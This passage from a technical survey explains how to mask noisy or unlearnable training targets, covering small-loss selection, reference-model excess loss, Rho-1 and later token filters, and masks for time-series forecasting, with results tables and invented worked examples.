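The two groups did differ in how the predictions changed. For the hard dogs, the probability of "dog" rose faster than that of any other class, though it was still low. For the mislabelled cats, the probability of "cat" rose slightly faster than that of "dog". Pan and colleagues therefore track the gap between the probability of the given label and that of each other class. They keep a target if a statistical test indicates that all the gaps are rising. This method can recover correct labels that a loss cut would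 reject, but it relies on the correct class being the most common label for similar images.

### How early mistakes persist

Masking changes the losses that later masks depend on. Training on a target lowers its loss, so a wrong label that the first mask misses looks more correct as training continues. The loss on a masked target falls only if the network learns to predict that target from other examples.

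In the house sales example, this can make an early mistake permanent. Suppose that during the warm-up the model has learned the ordinary price of $2,000 per square metre but not yet the surcharge for large houses, so w = 2 and v = 0. House F then has a residual of 2,520, and house G, the mansion, has one of 1,200. If the mask drops one target, it drops F, and training on G can then raise v to its correct value of 4. If it drops two, it also drops G, so v receives no gradient. G's residual then stays at 1,200, and the mask drops G in every later round.

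Co-teaching weakens this loop but doesn't remove it, because two networks that learn from each other's choices can end up making the same errors. Co-teaching+ is meant to delay this by updating only on examples for which the networks make different predictions. Shen and Sanghavi restart from random weights, which removes whatever the previous network memorised but requires a full training run per round.

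Another method scores each target with a model that did not train on it. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) found that this did not consistently improve detection, and that most methods did better with scores from a model trained on the same targets. Such a held-out score comes from a model that cannot have memorised that target's label, but the model learns from fewer examples, and because some of their labels are also noisy, its mistakes are not independent of the annotators'.

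### Results on human labels

Human labeling errors are somewhat harder to detect than random ones, but detection depends more on when the loss is measured. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on noisy labels and used the AUC to measure how well its losses identified the wrong ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher loss than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

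| Labels | AUC after 2 epochs | AUC after 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% random labels | 0.992 | 0.757 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst human labels | 0.980 | 0.757 |
| CIFAR-100N, human labels | 0.932 | 0.799 |

By epoch 40 the network had fitted almost all the wrong labels, so their losses had fallen. Anyone who controls the training run should therefore score targets early, or save an early checkpoint to score them with later.

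Li and colleagues propose a different score for cases where only the finished model is available. For each example, they find which parameters its gradient would change most and compare this pattern with the average pattern for each class. If the pattern fits better after they relabel the example as another class, they flag the original label as wrong. On the worst CIFAR-10N labels, the score had an AUC of 0.965 after 40 epochs. Across 11 noisy datasets, some with human labels and others with artificial noise, average accuracy was 90.2% after retraining without the flagged examples. It was 85.8% when the same number of examples were removed by their final loss, because a quarter of those examples had correct labels.

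Plausible human errors remained difficult to detect. On CIFAR-100N, the gradient method found 54% of the wrong labels that were in a different broad group of classes from the correct label, but only 28% of those in the same group.

Better detection does not always lead to a large gain in accuracy. *ε-Softmax* (2025) reports each method's accuracy at its best epoch on human labels, so ordinary training has the benefit of early stopping. On the worst CIFAR-10N labels, cross-entropy reached 77.7%, generalised cross-entropy (a robust loss) reached 80.7%, and a method from the group using selection or semi-supervised learning reached 83.3%. On CIFAR-100N, the figures were 55.5%, 56.7% and 57.9%. The last method's advantage over the robust loss was 2.6 points on CIFAR-10N and 1.2 on CIFAR-100N.

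The highest published scores usually come from methods that do more than mask. DivideMix, for example, treats rejected images as unlabelled data. *ChronoSelect* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such reuse contributes by adding it in stages, though with artificial image-dependent errors in 40% of the labels.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| All images, ordinary training | 68.0% | 49.1% |
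| Only images selected as clean | 92.5% | 71.2% |
| Also rejected images, without their labels | 93.3% | 73.9% |
| Also borderline images, with a robust loss | 96.1% | 78.3% |

Selection accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary training. But the borderline images added another 3 to 4 points, so a mask that discards them loses useful information.

Testing on artificial noise can also lead to choosing the wrong score. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) compared two scores for choosing training examples. One beat the other under every artificial corruption tested, but did worse on human labels with 40% errors.

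### A test on labels written by language models

Language models now produce many of the labels used to train smaller models, and their errors follow distinctive patterns. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, tested masks on such labels for named entity recognition, the task of finding names and other specific terms in text. Each token gets an entity label, such as "chemical" or "disease", or the label O, for "outside", if it belongs to no entity.

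Two large language models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, labeled four collections of text using several prompting methods. A small model, DistilBERT, was then trained on three versions of the labels for each collection and tested on correct labels. The scores are F1, which combines the share of predicted entities that are right with the share of true entities the model finds.

Their masks apply only to tokens where the small model's prediction disagrees with the label. After a warm-up of 150 steps, the mask drops such a token if the model's confidence in its prediction is below a threshold. The threshold is updated three times during training, using a two-part mixture fitted to these confidences.

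Unlike small-loss selection, this rule can drop targets with lower losses than those it keeps. If the model gives another label a probability of 95%, the given label has a probability of at most 5% and a loss of at least about 3. The published formula keeps this target but drops targets where the model disagrees with the label less confidently. The study therefore tests masks based on the model's own predictions, and is only indirect evidence about ranking targets by loss.

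The table gives average F1 over the three versions of the labels.

| Mask | BC5CDR | NoiseBench | OntoNotes | Wikigold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 73.7 | 58.7 | 62.2 |
| All disagreements, one threshold | 64.4 | 73.6 | 56.9 | 62.4 |
| Suspected missing entities | 70.7 | 73.5 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Suspected wrong entity labels | 68.8 | 75.7 | 56.6 | 63.2 |
| Both kinds, separate thresholds | 67.2 | 73.1 | 56.7 | 62.1 |

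On BC5CDR, a collection of medical texts labelled for chemicals and diseases, masking all disagreements with a single threshold cut F1 by 5.2 points. Masking only suspected missing entities, meaning tokens labelled O that the model considers part of an entity, raised it by 1.1 points. XLM-RoBERTa, a larger model, showed the same pattern on OntoNotes, where masking all disagreements lowered its score from 62.5 to 52.5 and masking only suspected missing entities raised it to 63.8.

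### Why the type of error matters

Most tokens in a text are labeled O, so a model that has learned little predicts O almost everywhere. Suppose a sentence mentions ibuprofen and the language model failed to label it. If the small model predicts "chemical" anyway, it has probably learned the word from other sentences, and the disagreement is reasonable evidence of a missing label. If instead the label is "chemical" and the small model predicts O, the label may be wrong, or the small model may not have learned yet what a chemical is. In the second case, masking the token removes one of the few examples it could learn from.

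A single threshold applies equally to both kinds of disagreement, even though the model's confidence tends to differ between O tokens and entity tokens. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that masking entity labels could make training collapse, because the model had no entities left to learn from. To prevent this, they masked entity labels only if the model predicted at least a tenth as many entity tokens as the labels contained.

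The single threshold removes useful information when the labels are correct. On BC5CDR with correct labels, it lowered F1 from 83.6 to 74.2, while the mask for missing entities lowered F1 only to 83.3.

The best mask also depended on the kind of label errors. Missing entities made up 49% to 63% of the errors in the three BC5CDR versions. NoiseBench had more entities that had the wrong type or should not have been labeled, and masking suspect entity labels worked best there. In 9 of the 12 versions, the best mask was aimed at the most common kind of error. Using both masks did worse than using the better one alone, even with separate thresholds, because it removed too many tokens. With both masks, the training loss fell sharply, but F1 on the noisy validation data did not improve.

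The same pattern appeared on labels from crowd workers, where 62% of the errors were missing entities. The mask for missing entities raised F1 from 64.4 to 66.1, while using one threshold for all disagreements lowered F1 to 61.0.

### The gap to the oracle mask

Merdjanovska and colleagues also trained with an oracle mask on NoiseBench. The resulting F1 scores came close to the 89.9 achieved by training on correct labels. The best practical mask raised the average F1 for language-model labels from 73.7 to 75.7, about an eighth of the gap to 89.9. The remaining correct labels were therefore enough to train a good model, and the main difficulty was finding the wrong ones.

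In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, an oracle mask did not help, because the wrong tokens stayed in the text as context. In entity recognition, the text is correct and the labels are not part of the input, so masking a wrong label removes its whole effect.

A second oracle mask removed a wrong label only while the small model disagreed with it. This also helped, but less than removing all the wrong labels, because a mask based on disagreement cannot find errors that the small model has already learned. Such errors are common because a language model used as an annotator tends to repeat its mistakes. When Merdjanovska and colleagues compared a trained XLM-RoBERTa with its annotator on the test texts, 79% of the entities that the small model missed were in places where the language model had also made an error.

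Better thresholds alone therefore cannot close the gap, and finding the errors a model has learned requires outside evidence, such as a second model's loss or a hand-checked sample. Even a small sample would also show which kind of error is most common, and so which mask to use. Without such a sample, Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend masking only suspected missing entities. With DistilBERT, this lowered F1 by at most 1.6 points when the labels were correct. But with XLM-RoBERTa on expert labels, the average over three runs fell from 90.2 to 60.2, with a spread so wide that one run must have failed almost completely.

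## Telling unlearnable targets from unlearned ones with a reference model

Small-loss selection cannot tell a wrong target from one that the network has not learned yet, because both have a high loss. A reference model adds a second measurement, since its loss on a target estimates how predictable that target is. The excess loss is the difference between the two:

excess loss = current model's loss − reference model's loss

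Take three invented tokens from a web page about mathematics:

| Token | Current loss | Reference loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mistyped digit | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| An algebra term the model has not learned | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| "Of" in "a lot of" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A mask that drops every loss above 3 removes both the mistyped digit and the algebra term, leaving only "of", which the model already predicts well. A mask that keeps only excess losses above 1 leaves the algebra term. The subtraction also works for numerical losses, as in forecasting. With cross-entropy, the excess loss is the logarithm of the reference model's probability divided by the current model's. The reference model gives the algebra term about 55 times the probability that the current model does. For the mistyped digit the ratio is only 1.2, because training on other text does little to make a typing error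 predictable.

An earlier method, from Kang and Hashimoto's *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020), used the plain loss, dropping the examples with the highest losses while training text generators. For summaries, it scored 23.2 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference summaries, compared with 22.8 for each of two common ways of sampling text from a model. On a task that turns structured data into sentences, BLEU, another overlap measure, rose from 0.64 to 0.72. Kang and Hashimoto did not expect such measures to capture the full benefit, because a model scores higher on them by imitating the reference texts, including any invented facts.

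### Deriving the rule

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, derived the subtraction from a goal, which is to train on whichever example would most improve predictions on data outside the training set. Training on every candidate to find out would cost far too much, but probability theory offers a shortcut. Let D be the data the model has already learned from, H a held-out set, and (x, y) a candidate example. There are two ways to write the joint probability of the label y and the labels in H:

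p(y | x, D) × p(H | D, x, y) = p(H | D) × p(y | x, D, H)

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

log p(H | D, x, y) − log p(H | D) = log p(y | x, D, H) − log p(y | x, D)

The left side is how much learning the candidate improves the model's predictions on the held-out data H. The right side is the candidate's current loss minus its loss under a model that has also learned H. A target therefore helps to predict the held-out data exactly as much as the held-out data help to predict the target. If learning H would raise the probability of a label from 0.1 to 0.8, learning that label would make the held-out labels eight times as probable. Learning H doesn't make a randomly wrong label more probable, so learning that label doesn't improve predictions on H.

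The equation is exact only for an ideal Bayesian learner. For neural networks, Mindermann and colleagues approximated it by using ordinary gradient descent, training the reference model on H alone instead of on D and H together, and making that model smaller than the main model. The resulting score, which they call the reducible holdout loss, is the excess loss computed with a reference model trained on held-out data.

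They checked these approximations on handwritten digits against a method that needed far more computation because it retrained five networks after every step. With all three approximations, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.51, where 1 would mean the same order. Some of the disagreement arose because the runs selected different examples and diverged. Still, the practical rule follows the derivation only loosely, so it has to be justified by experiments.

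### Why the reference model needs held-out data

In the derivation, H does not contain the candidate. A reference model trained on the candidate could memorise a wrong label. Its loss on the mistyped digit might then be 0.1 instead of 4.8, which would raise the excess loss from 0.2 to 4.9 and put the error at the top of the ranking.

Mindermann and colleagues tested something close to this on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. With a fixed reference model, the main network reached 88.6% accuracy. When the reference model kept learning from the examples that the rule selected, the main network trained on more wrong labels and reached 86.1%. Memorisation may not be the only cause, because the examples were selected to suit the main network, and the reference model's own accuracy fell as it trained on them.

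Setting data aside is a significant loss when there is little of it. The alternative is to split the training set in two, train a reference model on each half, and use each model to score the half it did not train on. This takes no more computation than training one reference model on everything.

### Results on noisy labels

In the main experiments, the program drew a large batch at each step and trained on the 10% of examples with the highest scores. The table gives final test accuracy for four ways of choosing the examples. Clothing-1M, a collection of about a million web photographs, already contains many labelling errors. Mindermann and colleagues added 10% random errors to the other three datasets.

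| Dataset | Random choice | Highest current loss | Lowest reference loss | Highest reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85% | 28% | 62% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 4% | 43% | 60% |
| CINIC-10 | 78% | 16% | 64% | 82% |
| Clothing-1M | 70% | 65% | 48% | 72% |

Choosing the examples with the highest losses filled the batches with wrong labels. Choosing those with the lowest reference losses avoided wrong labels but did worse than random choice, because it repeatedly chose easy examples. Both measurements were necessary. But the comparison omits small-loss selection, so it does not show how much a reference model improves on the masks most people would try first.

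Avoiding wrong labels also explains only part of the gain. Without added noise, the method improved on random choice by 4 points on CIFAR-10, 7 on CIFAR-100 and 3 on CINIC-10, compared with 6, 10 and 4 with noise. Some of this improvement probably came from extra data, because only the reducible-loss method used the held-out images, through its reference model. When the two-halves design gave both methods the same data, the gains without added noise were 1.4, 0.3 and 2.0 points.

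To keep one example in ten, the current model has to compute the loss of all ten, which takes about three times as much computation as the training step itself. Mindermann and colleagues mostly counted training epochs and assumed that spare machines could do the scoring. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, tested the rule independently for language models, with and without counting the scoring in the training budget. Later work cites their study as showing that such batch selection is not computationally efficient. Masking single tokens avoids much of the extra computation, because a language model computes the loss of every token in a text anyway, but the reference model still has to score them.

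### Rho-1 and single tokens

Fan and Jaggi (2023), in *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining*, extended the reducible loss to language models, using a small reference model to score whole training samples. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, applied the idea to single tokens. They first continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and tracked its loss on about 320,000 validation tokens.

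| Loss over the course of training | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Low throughout | 51% |
| High, then low | 26% |
| Low, then high | 12% |
| High throughout | 11% |

About 70% of the tokens that started with a high loss later had a low one. Masking high-loss tokens at the start would therefore have removed mostly tokens the model could learn. Lin and colleagues suggest that the tokens whose loss stayed high are inherently unpredictable, and found that many were noisy.

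Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train a reference model on a small, high-quality dataset. For mathematics they used 500 million tokens, some from curated collections and some written by GPT models.
2. Compute the reference model's loss on every token of the large corpus.
3. Train the main model on the full text, but include only the tokens with the highest excess loss in each batch. The share was 60% for TinyLlama and 70% for Mistral-7B, a larger model.

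Average accuracy on nine mathematics tests was 38.1% for TinyLlama with the mask and 21.6% without it. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 66.2% and 55.8%. After further fine-tuning on worked solutions, the mask's advantage was smaller, at 6.2 points for TinyLlama and 2.7 for Mistral-7B on a slightly different set of tests.

Besides removing noise, the mask gave the model information that the unmasked model lacked. The reference model had learned from curated problems and solutions, so a high excess loss marked tokens that resembled them. Lin and colleagues also tested a version without curated data, in which the reference model trained on the same web pages it then scored. The mask used that model's loss and the uncertainty of its predictions. This version raised the average on six tests from 21.5% to 24.8%. With the curated reference model, the average on the same tests was 44.1%, so removing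 unpredictable tokens accounts for perhaps a seventh of the improvement. The comparison is rough because the two versions score tokens differently.

Training the reference model on the text it scores breaks the rule that this text should be held out. It probably did little harm here, because the model was trained on each page only about once and had little opportunity to memorise the errors.

### Later methods for fine-tuning

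*ssToken* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) replaces the separate reference model with an earlier version of the model being trained. Its loss score for a token is the earlier model's loss minus the current model's, so it favours tokens on which the model has improved. If the loss on the algebra term has fallen from 5.0 to 3.0 since fine-tuning began, the term scores 2.0, while a mistyped digit whose loss has barely moved scores close to zero.

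But an algebra term still at 5.0 also scores zero. The score shows which targets the model is currently learning, but it cannot separate targets the model has not yet learned from those it will never learn. At the start of fine-tuning the two versions are identical, so this part of the selection is almost random. A wrong target that the model begins to memorise would also score higher.

Qin and colleagues give equal weight to this score and a second one based on attention, the weights with which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. The second score favours answer tokens that draw heavily on the user's request. The team fine-tuned four models on 50,000 examples and averaged the results over ten benchmarks. Each mask kept 60% of the answer tokens, or 80% for the largest model. The excess-loss column uses Lin and colleagues' rule, with a reference model trained on 10,000 selected examples.

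| Model | No mask | Random mask | Excess loss | ssToken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.4 | 49.8 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 57.4 | 59.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.7 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 64.5 | 64.6 | 64.8 | 65.8 |

The excess-loss rule helped both Llama models but made almost no difference to the larger Qwen model. On the smaller Qwen model, it did worse than no mask and slightly worse than a random one. ssToken gained between 0.8 and 2.2 points. On three of the four models, more than half of that gain came from a single benchmark, TyDiQA, which tests question answering in several languages. Random masks lowered scores by at most one point, so these models could lose many training targets without much harm.

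A February 2026 method, XTF, uses no reference model. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets*, object that a reference model is reliable only if its own training data are free of noise, which earlier work had not shown. XTF scores tokens with the base model before fine-tuning and masks a token that meets any of these conditions:

- Its attention score is extremely low, which suggests that it matters little to the model's reasoning.
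- The model already gives it a probability above 95%.
- Its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, is far from the average for the task.

The next table gives accuracy averaged over ten combinations of model and fine-tuning method. TokenCleaning is a variant of excess-loss selection, and example filtering drops whole examples.

| Method | Mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
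| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.1% | 30.4% |
| Example filtering | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| Excess loss | 40.5% | 33.5% |
| TokenCleaning | 41.0% | 33.7% |
| XTF | 45.7% | 37.1% |

The excess-loss rule beat ordinary fine-tuning on average but did worse in 3 of the 20 cases, including one where it lowered mathematics accuracy from 42.9% to 37.3%. Single results from this study should be treated cautiously, however, because some training runs seem to have gone badly. After ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 13.6%, while a 3-billion-parameter one scored 35.5%.

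XTF's results are also weak evidence about noise. The most useful of its three conditions on its own was masking tokens the model already predicts with near certainty, and those are rarely errors. A wrong number in a worked solution would probably meet none of the conditions, because it is surprising, relevant to the task and important to the steps that follow.

### Masking a token or dropping the record

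If one token in a document is bad, a filter can mask that token or discard the document. Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (October 2026) compared these options directly in *Surprise Masking*, a study aimed at protecting privacy. They fine-tuned a language model on 11,250 chats about programming, 10,000 of which contained an invented private value such as an account number or a recovery code. A public reference model that had never seen these values scored every run of four tokens by its average loss. The mask covered tokens in consistently surprising runs and exact copies of them elsewhere.

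The main measure of usefulness is pass@5, the percentage of 300 programming prompts for which at least one of five attempts passes the tests. The tasks use a software library newer than the model, and the model could solve none of them before fine-tuning. In the privacy test, an attacker received about three quarters of each private value and had 128 attempts to complete it.

| Treatment of surprising tokens | pass@5 | Private values recovered |
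|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 66.3% |
| Mask the loss | 66.9% | 2.3% |
| Mask the loss and hide the tokens from the context | 67.7% | 4.0% |
| Discard every record that contains one | 28.0% | 2.0% |

Loss masking gave almost as much privacy as discarding records and kept the coding ability. Its lead over no mask is within the variation between runs. The 28.0% for discarding is harder to interpret because it comes from a single run and because discarding left only 293 records. The number of training steps stayed the same, so the model went through those records about 77 times instead of twice. At least 957 of the 1,250 chats without private values were also discarded, because each contained a harmless but surprising token. A more precise filter would have made discarding look less bad.

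A fairer comparison also favors filtering tokens over whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models on web text with medical content filtered out, to see whether they could remove one ability and keep others. They varied the amount filtered from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of ability on medical text, filtering tokens hurt performance on biology text less than filtering documents did.

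The advantage of masking small units should carry over to noise, since a document with one typing error still has hundreds of correct targets. Leaving the bad tokens in the context was harmless in the privacy study, but harmful in Yuan and colleagues' experiment with wrong tokens.

The surprise rule carries over less well because it uses only the reference model's loss and subtracts nothing from it. In the three-token example, it would keep the algebra term only because the reference model already predicts algebra well. If the subject is new to the reference model, useful tokens are surprising too. Tyagi and colleagues saw this in a second dataset, where the unwanted content was personal coding habits. Their medium-strength mask lowered pass@5 from 35.0% with no mask to 20.6%, while a random mask of the same size lowered it only to 33.9%.

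Surprise can also fail to detect plausible errors. Tyagi and colleagues measured how well it separated several kinds of unwanted content from ordinary content. The AUC was 0.99 for useless lines of code that an attacker had inserted into programs, but 0.50, no better than chance, for fabricated citations mixed with real ones.

### How a reference model can mislead

Held-out data protect only against random errors. If annotators label most huskies in snow "wolf", the reference model learns the same mistake from the held-out set, so the wrong label has a low reference loss. As long as the current model predicts "husky", the label also has a high excess loss, and the mask keeps it.

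A weak reference model can make learnable targets look unlearnable, but this causes trouble less often than one might expect. On Clothing-1M, Mindermann and colleagues used a reference model with only 62% accuracy to train a network that reached 72%. On CIFAR-10, a reference model with 21 times fewer parameters than the main network sped up training at least as much as a full-sized one. A weak model can still be good enough if it predicts most correct labels somewhat better than random ones.

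The method fails if the reference model has not learned the pattern at all. In modular addition, a model that has not learned the rule gives high losses to both right and wrong answers. Rare cases cause the same problem at any model size. A reference model that did not train on house G, the mansion, would predict $1.2 million, half the true price, and so would a current model that has not learned the surcharge for large houses. The excess loss is then zero, and the mask drops a correct record as if it were unlearnable.

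A reference model also passes on the biases in its training data. When Lin and colleagues trained on the tokens their mathematics model selected, the loss on the remaining tokens rose significantly. This is acceptable if mathematics is the only goal, but a general model would lose other abilities. A reference model trained on GPT-written solutions may also fail to distinguish a correct proof in an unusual style from noise.

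The choice of reference data therefore depends on the kind of error. A random held-out sample is enough when the mistakes are random, even if the sample contains similar mistakes. If the mistakes follow a rule, the reference model needs corrected labels, which should cover the same range of cases that the final model will have to handle.

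## Masking uncertain and anomalous time steps in forecasting

Fu, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Learning for Deep Time Series Forecasting*, use two masks to reduce overfitting. One selects time steps to drop using a form of excess loss, and the other drops time steps where the network's forecasts are unstable. When they trained a network called iTransformer without the masks on hourly readings from an electricity transformer, its test error began to rise after the third epoch. With both masks, the error levelled off instead and was 8.1% lower.

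Two kinds of time step are thought to interfere with training a forecasting network. At uncertain steps, noise pushes the gradient in random directions. At anomalous steps, a broken sensor or an exceptional event leaves a large residual, which pulls the network toward a value it cannot predict.

### How the two masks work

A forecasting network takes the last L values of a series and predicts the next F. In training, the window of L + F values slides forward one step at a time, so in each epoch the network predicts most time steps F times, each time from a different stretch of history.

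The uncertainty mask uses the spread of those repeated forecasts. For one time step with n recent residuals εᵢ, it computes

σ² = (1/n) Σ (εᵢ − ε̄)²

H = ½ ln(2πeσ²)

where ε̄ is the average residual and H is the entropy of a bell curve with variance σ². The mask drops the steps with the highest entropy, a share r_u of the total. Since H rises whenever σ² rises, ranking by entropy is the same as ranking by variance.

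The anomaly mask needs a reference model, which Fu and colleagues call the estimation model. They use DLinear, which splits a series into a trend and a remainder and forecasts with simple linear layers. If ŷ is the network's forecast and g is DLinear's, the score of a target y is

S = |y − ŷ| − |y − g|

This is the excess loss with absolute residuals in place of losses. The mask drops the lowest scores, a share r_a of each window.

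The full procedure is:

1. Train DLinear on the training data until it has converged.
2. For each batch, compute the network's forecasts and store the residuals.
3. From the second epoch on, apply the uncertainty mask. Its threshold covers the whole training series and changes once per epoch.
4. Apply the anomaly mask, with a separate threshold for each window.
5. Average the squared error over the steps that remain, and update the network.

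The uncertainty threshold is shared across windows because a separate one for each window would always drop the most uncertain steps, even from calm windows where those steps are normal. Residuals shrink during an epoch, so later windows would score lower and distort a single anomaly threshold, which is why that threshold is set for each window. Both masks treat each variable separately, so they can drop a temperature reading and keep the load reading from the same hour.

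DLinear trains on the same data it scores, whereas Mindermann and colleagues used held-out data for their reference model. Fu and colleagues argue that a linear model is too simple to memorise much, and that a held-out stretch of a changing series may lack patterns that occur elsewhere. In *Filter, Augment, Forecast*, Taga, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) also found that a fixed reference model has limits when a series shifts, and they update theirs during training. In Mindermann and colleagues' test on mislabelled images, updating the reference model lowered accuracy, so whether to update it may depend on whether drift or noise is the bigger problem.

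### Five hours at a river gauge

The following invented readings, in centimetres, show what each mask does. The spread is the standard deviation of the network's forecasts for that hour from different windows.

| Hour | What happened | Recorded | Network | DLinear | S | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary flow | 200 | 205 | 203 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | Dam release that only DLinear has learned | 240 | 205 | 235 | 30 | 6 |
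| 3 | Driftwood hits the sensor | 500 | 210 | 210 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | Ordinary flow | 205 | 209 | 208 | 1 | 60 |
| 5 | Rise that only the network has learned | 230 | 226 | 210 | −16 | 40 |

Suppose each mask drops two of the five hours. A simple mask on the largest residuals would drop both the dam release (hour 2) and the fault (hour 3). The anomaly mask keeps the dam release and drops hours 3 and 5. It drops hour 5, a correct reading, because the network already predicts it much better than DLinear does.

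The uncertainty mask drops hours 4 and 5, whose readings are correct, and keeps hour 3, where driftwood caused a false reading of 500. Forecasts for hour 3 agree because the driftwood could not be predicted from the river's earlier readings. Forecasts for hours 4 and 5 vary widely because some of them used the false reading as an input and others did not.

### Disagreement between forecasts is not noise in the target

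The driftwood survives because of how the variance works. All the residuals for one time step share the same target, so it cancels:

εᵢ − ε̄ = (y − ŷᵢ) − (y − average ŷ) = average ŷ − ŷᵢ

The variance of the residuals therefore equals the variance of the forecasts. If the five forecasts for hour 3 were 207, 208, 210, 212 and 213, the standard deviation of the residuals would be about 2.3 whether the gauge had recorded 500 or 210. This is an interpretation of the published formulas, and Fu and colleagues instead describe the mask as a filter for noisy time steps.

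If this interpretation is right, the mask can miss noise entirely. A network that always predicts the average of a very noisy series gives consistent forecasts, and so does one that has memorised a wrong value from every window. The mask would instead tend to drop the hours after a false reading and turning points, where a slightly later window contains important new information.

Some of the disagreement also comes from training, because the network changes between one forecast and the next. Fu and colleagues prove that this adds an error of at most 4L_f·R·η·G(2K − 1) to the variance, where η is the learning rate and K is the number of training steps per epoch. L_f limits the network's sensitivity to its parameters, R limits its residuals and G limits its gradients. With a learning rate of 0.001, 250 steps per epoch and L_f, R and G all set to 1, the bound is about 2. A standardised series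 has a total variance of 1, so the bound guarantees little here, though the actual error may be far smaller.

A test on artificial data supports this interpretation. Fu and colleagues built a series from linear trends and daily, weekly and yearly waves, with no noise or anomalies, and trained iTransformer on it with one mask at a time.

| Mask | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
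| None | 0.0295 | 0.0838 |
| Uncertainty, 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0791 |
| Uncertainty, 10% | 0.1569 | 0.0848 |
| Uncertainty, 20% | 0.1640 | 0.1004 |
| Anomaly, 5% | 0.0299 | 0.0823 |
| Anomaly, 10% | 0.0294 | 0.0829 |
| Anomaly, 20% | 0.0293 | 0.0833 |

The anomaly mask did no appreciable harm. Fu and colleagues explain that a step it drops by mistake in one epoch can return in the next. A 10% uncertainty mask, however, increased the squared error more than fivefold, although every target it dropped was correct.

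The absolute error barely changed at that rate, so most forecasts must have stayed about as good as before while a few became very bad. This would happen if the mask kept dropping the same steps. The network would get no training on them, so its forecasts there would remain unstable and the mask would drop them again in the next epoch. Something similar happened with the mansion in the house example.

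The uncertainty mask did help on real data. Cheng and colleagues' finding that anomalies do the most damage near the end of the input window may explain why. A mask that drops the steps after a false reading would remove the targets that the network has to predict from those corrupted inputs. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

### Combining the masks

Fu and colleagues combine the two masks with a logical OR. Both masks use 1 for steps to keep, so training drops only the steps that both reject. In the river example, it drops only hour 5. The driftwood reading stays, and its weight in the averaged loss rises from a fifth to a quarter. A logical AND would drop hours 3, 4 and 5.

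The choice between OR and AND greatly affects how much data remains. If the masks were independent and each rejected 30% of steps, OR would drop 9% of steps and AND would drop 51%.

The experiments probably didn't use the rule as printed. To study each mask separately, Fu and colleagues vary its rate and set the other mask's rate to zero. A mask with a rate of zero keeps every step, so the printed OR rule would drop no steps and the results would be the same at every rate. But the error changed with the rate. On a dataset of exchange rates, it was lowest when the anomaly mask alone rejected 90% of steps. Either the program uses AND or it treats a missing mask as a special case.

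The official code, GestaltCogTeam's *Selective Learning for Deep Time Series Forecasting*, is an add-on to the forecasting library BasicTS. Its instructions explain how to set the two rates but not how the program combines the masks. Counting the dropped steps can help show which method it uses. With both rates at 30%, dropping about 9% of steps would suggest that the program combines the masks with OR, while dropping about 51% would suggest AND.

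### A pull toward the linear model

Fu and colleagues treat DLinear's residual as an estimate of the lowest residual any model could achieve. But a network's residual can be smaller than DLinear's, as it is at hour 5, and the score is then negative. The mask drops those steps first and keeps the ones where the network does worst compared with DLinear.

If S is positive, DLinear's forecast is closer to the target than the network's is, so it lies either between the network's forecast and the target or just beyond the target. Either way, a small training step that moves the network's forecast toward the target also moves it toward DLinear's.

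At an anomaly rate of 90%, only a tenth of the time steps in each window remain in the loss. If DLinear forecasts better than the network on at least a tenth of the steps, training on each remaining target moves the network's forecast toward DLinear's. A high anomaly rate may therefore work partly by making a complicated network behave more like a simple one. This is also an interpretation of the formulas, and it ignores how each update affects other forecasts.

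Fu and colleagues use the 90% rate for Exchange, a dataset of daily exchange rates for eight countries. They explain this choice by the many unpredictable anomalies in currency markets. But exchange rates behave much like random walks, so it is hard to beat a forecast close to the latest value. Pushing the model toward simplicity would therefore help even if no reading were anomalous.

The evidence for such a pull is indirect. When Fu and colleagues tried four reference models, the simpler ones worked better on Exchange and the hourly transformer data, while the more complex ones worked better on weather data, though the differences were small. Any such pull can't have been complete, because an older network called Informer still had an error of 0.814 on Exchange after masking, compared with 0.335 to 0.527 for the other five networks. The question would be easier to settle if the main results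 included DLinear's own error.

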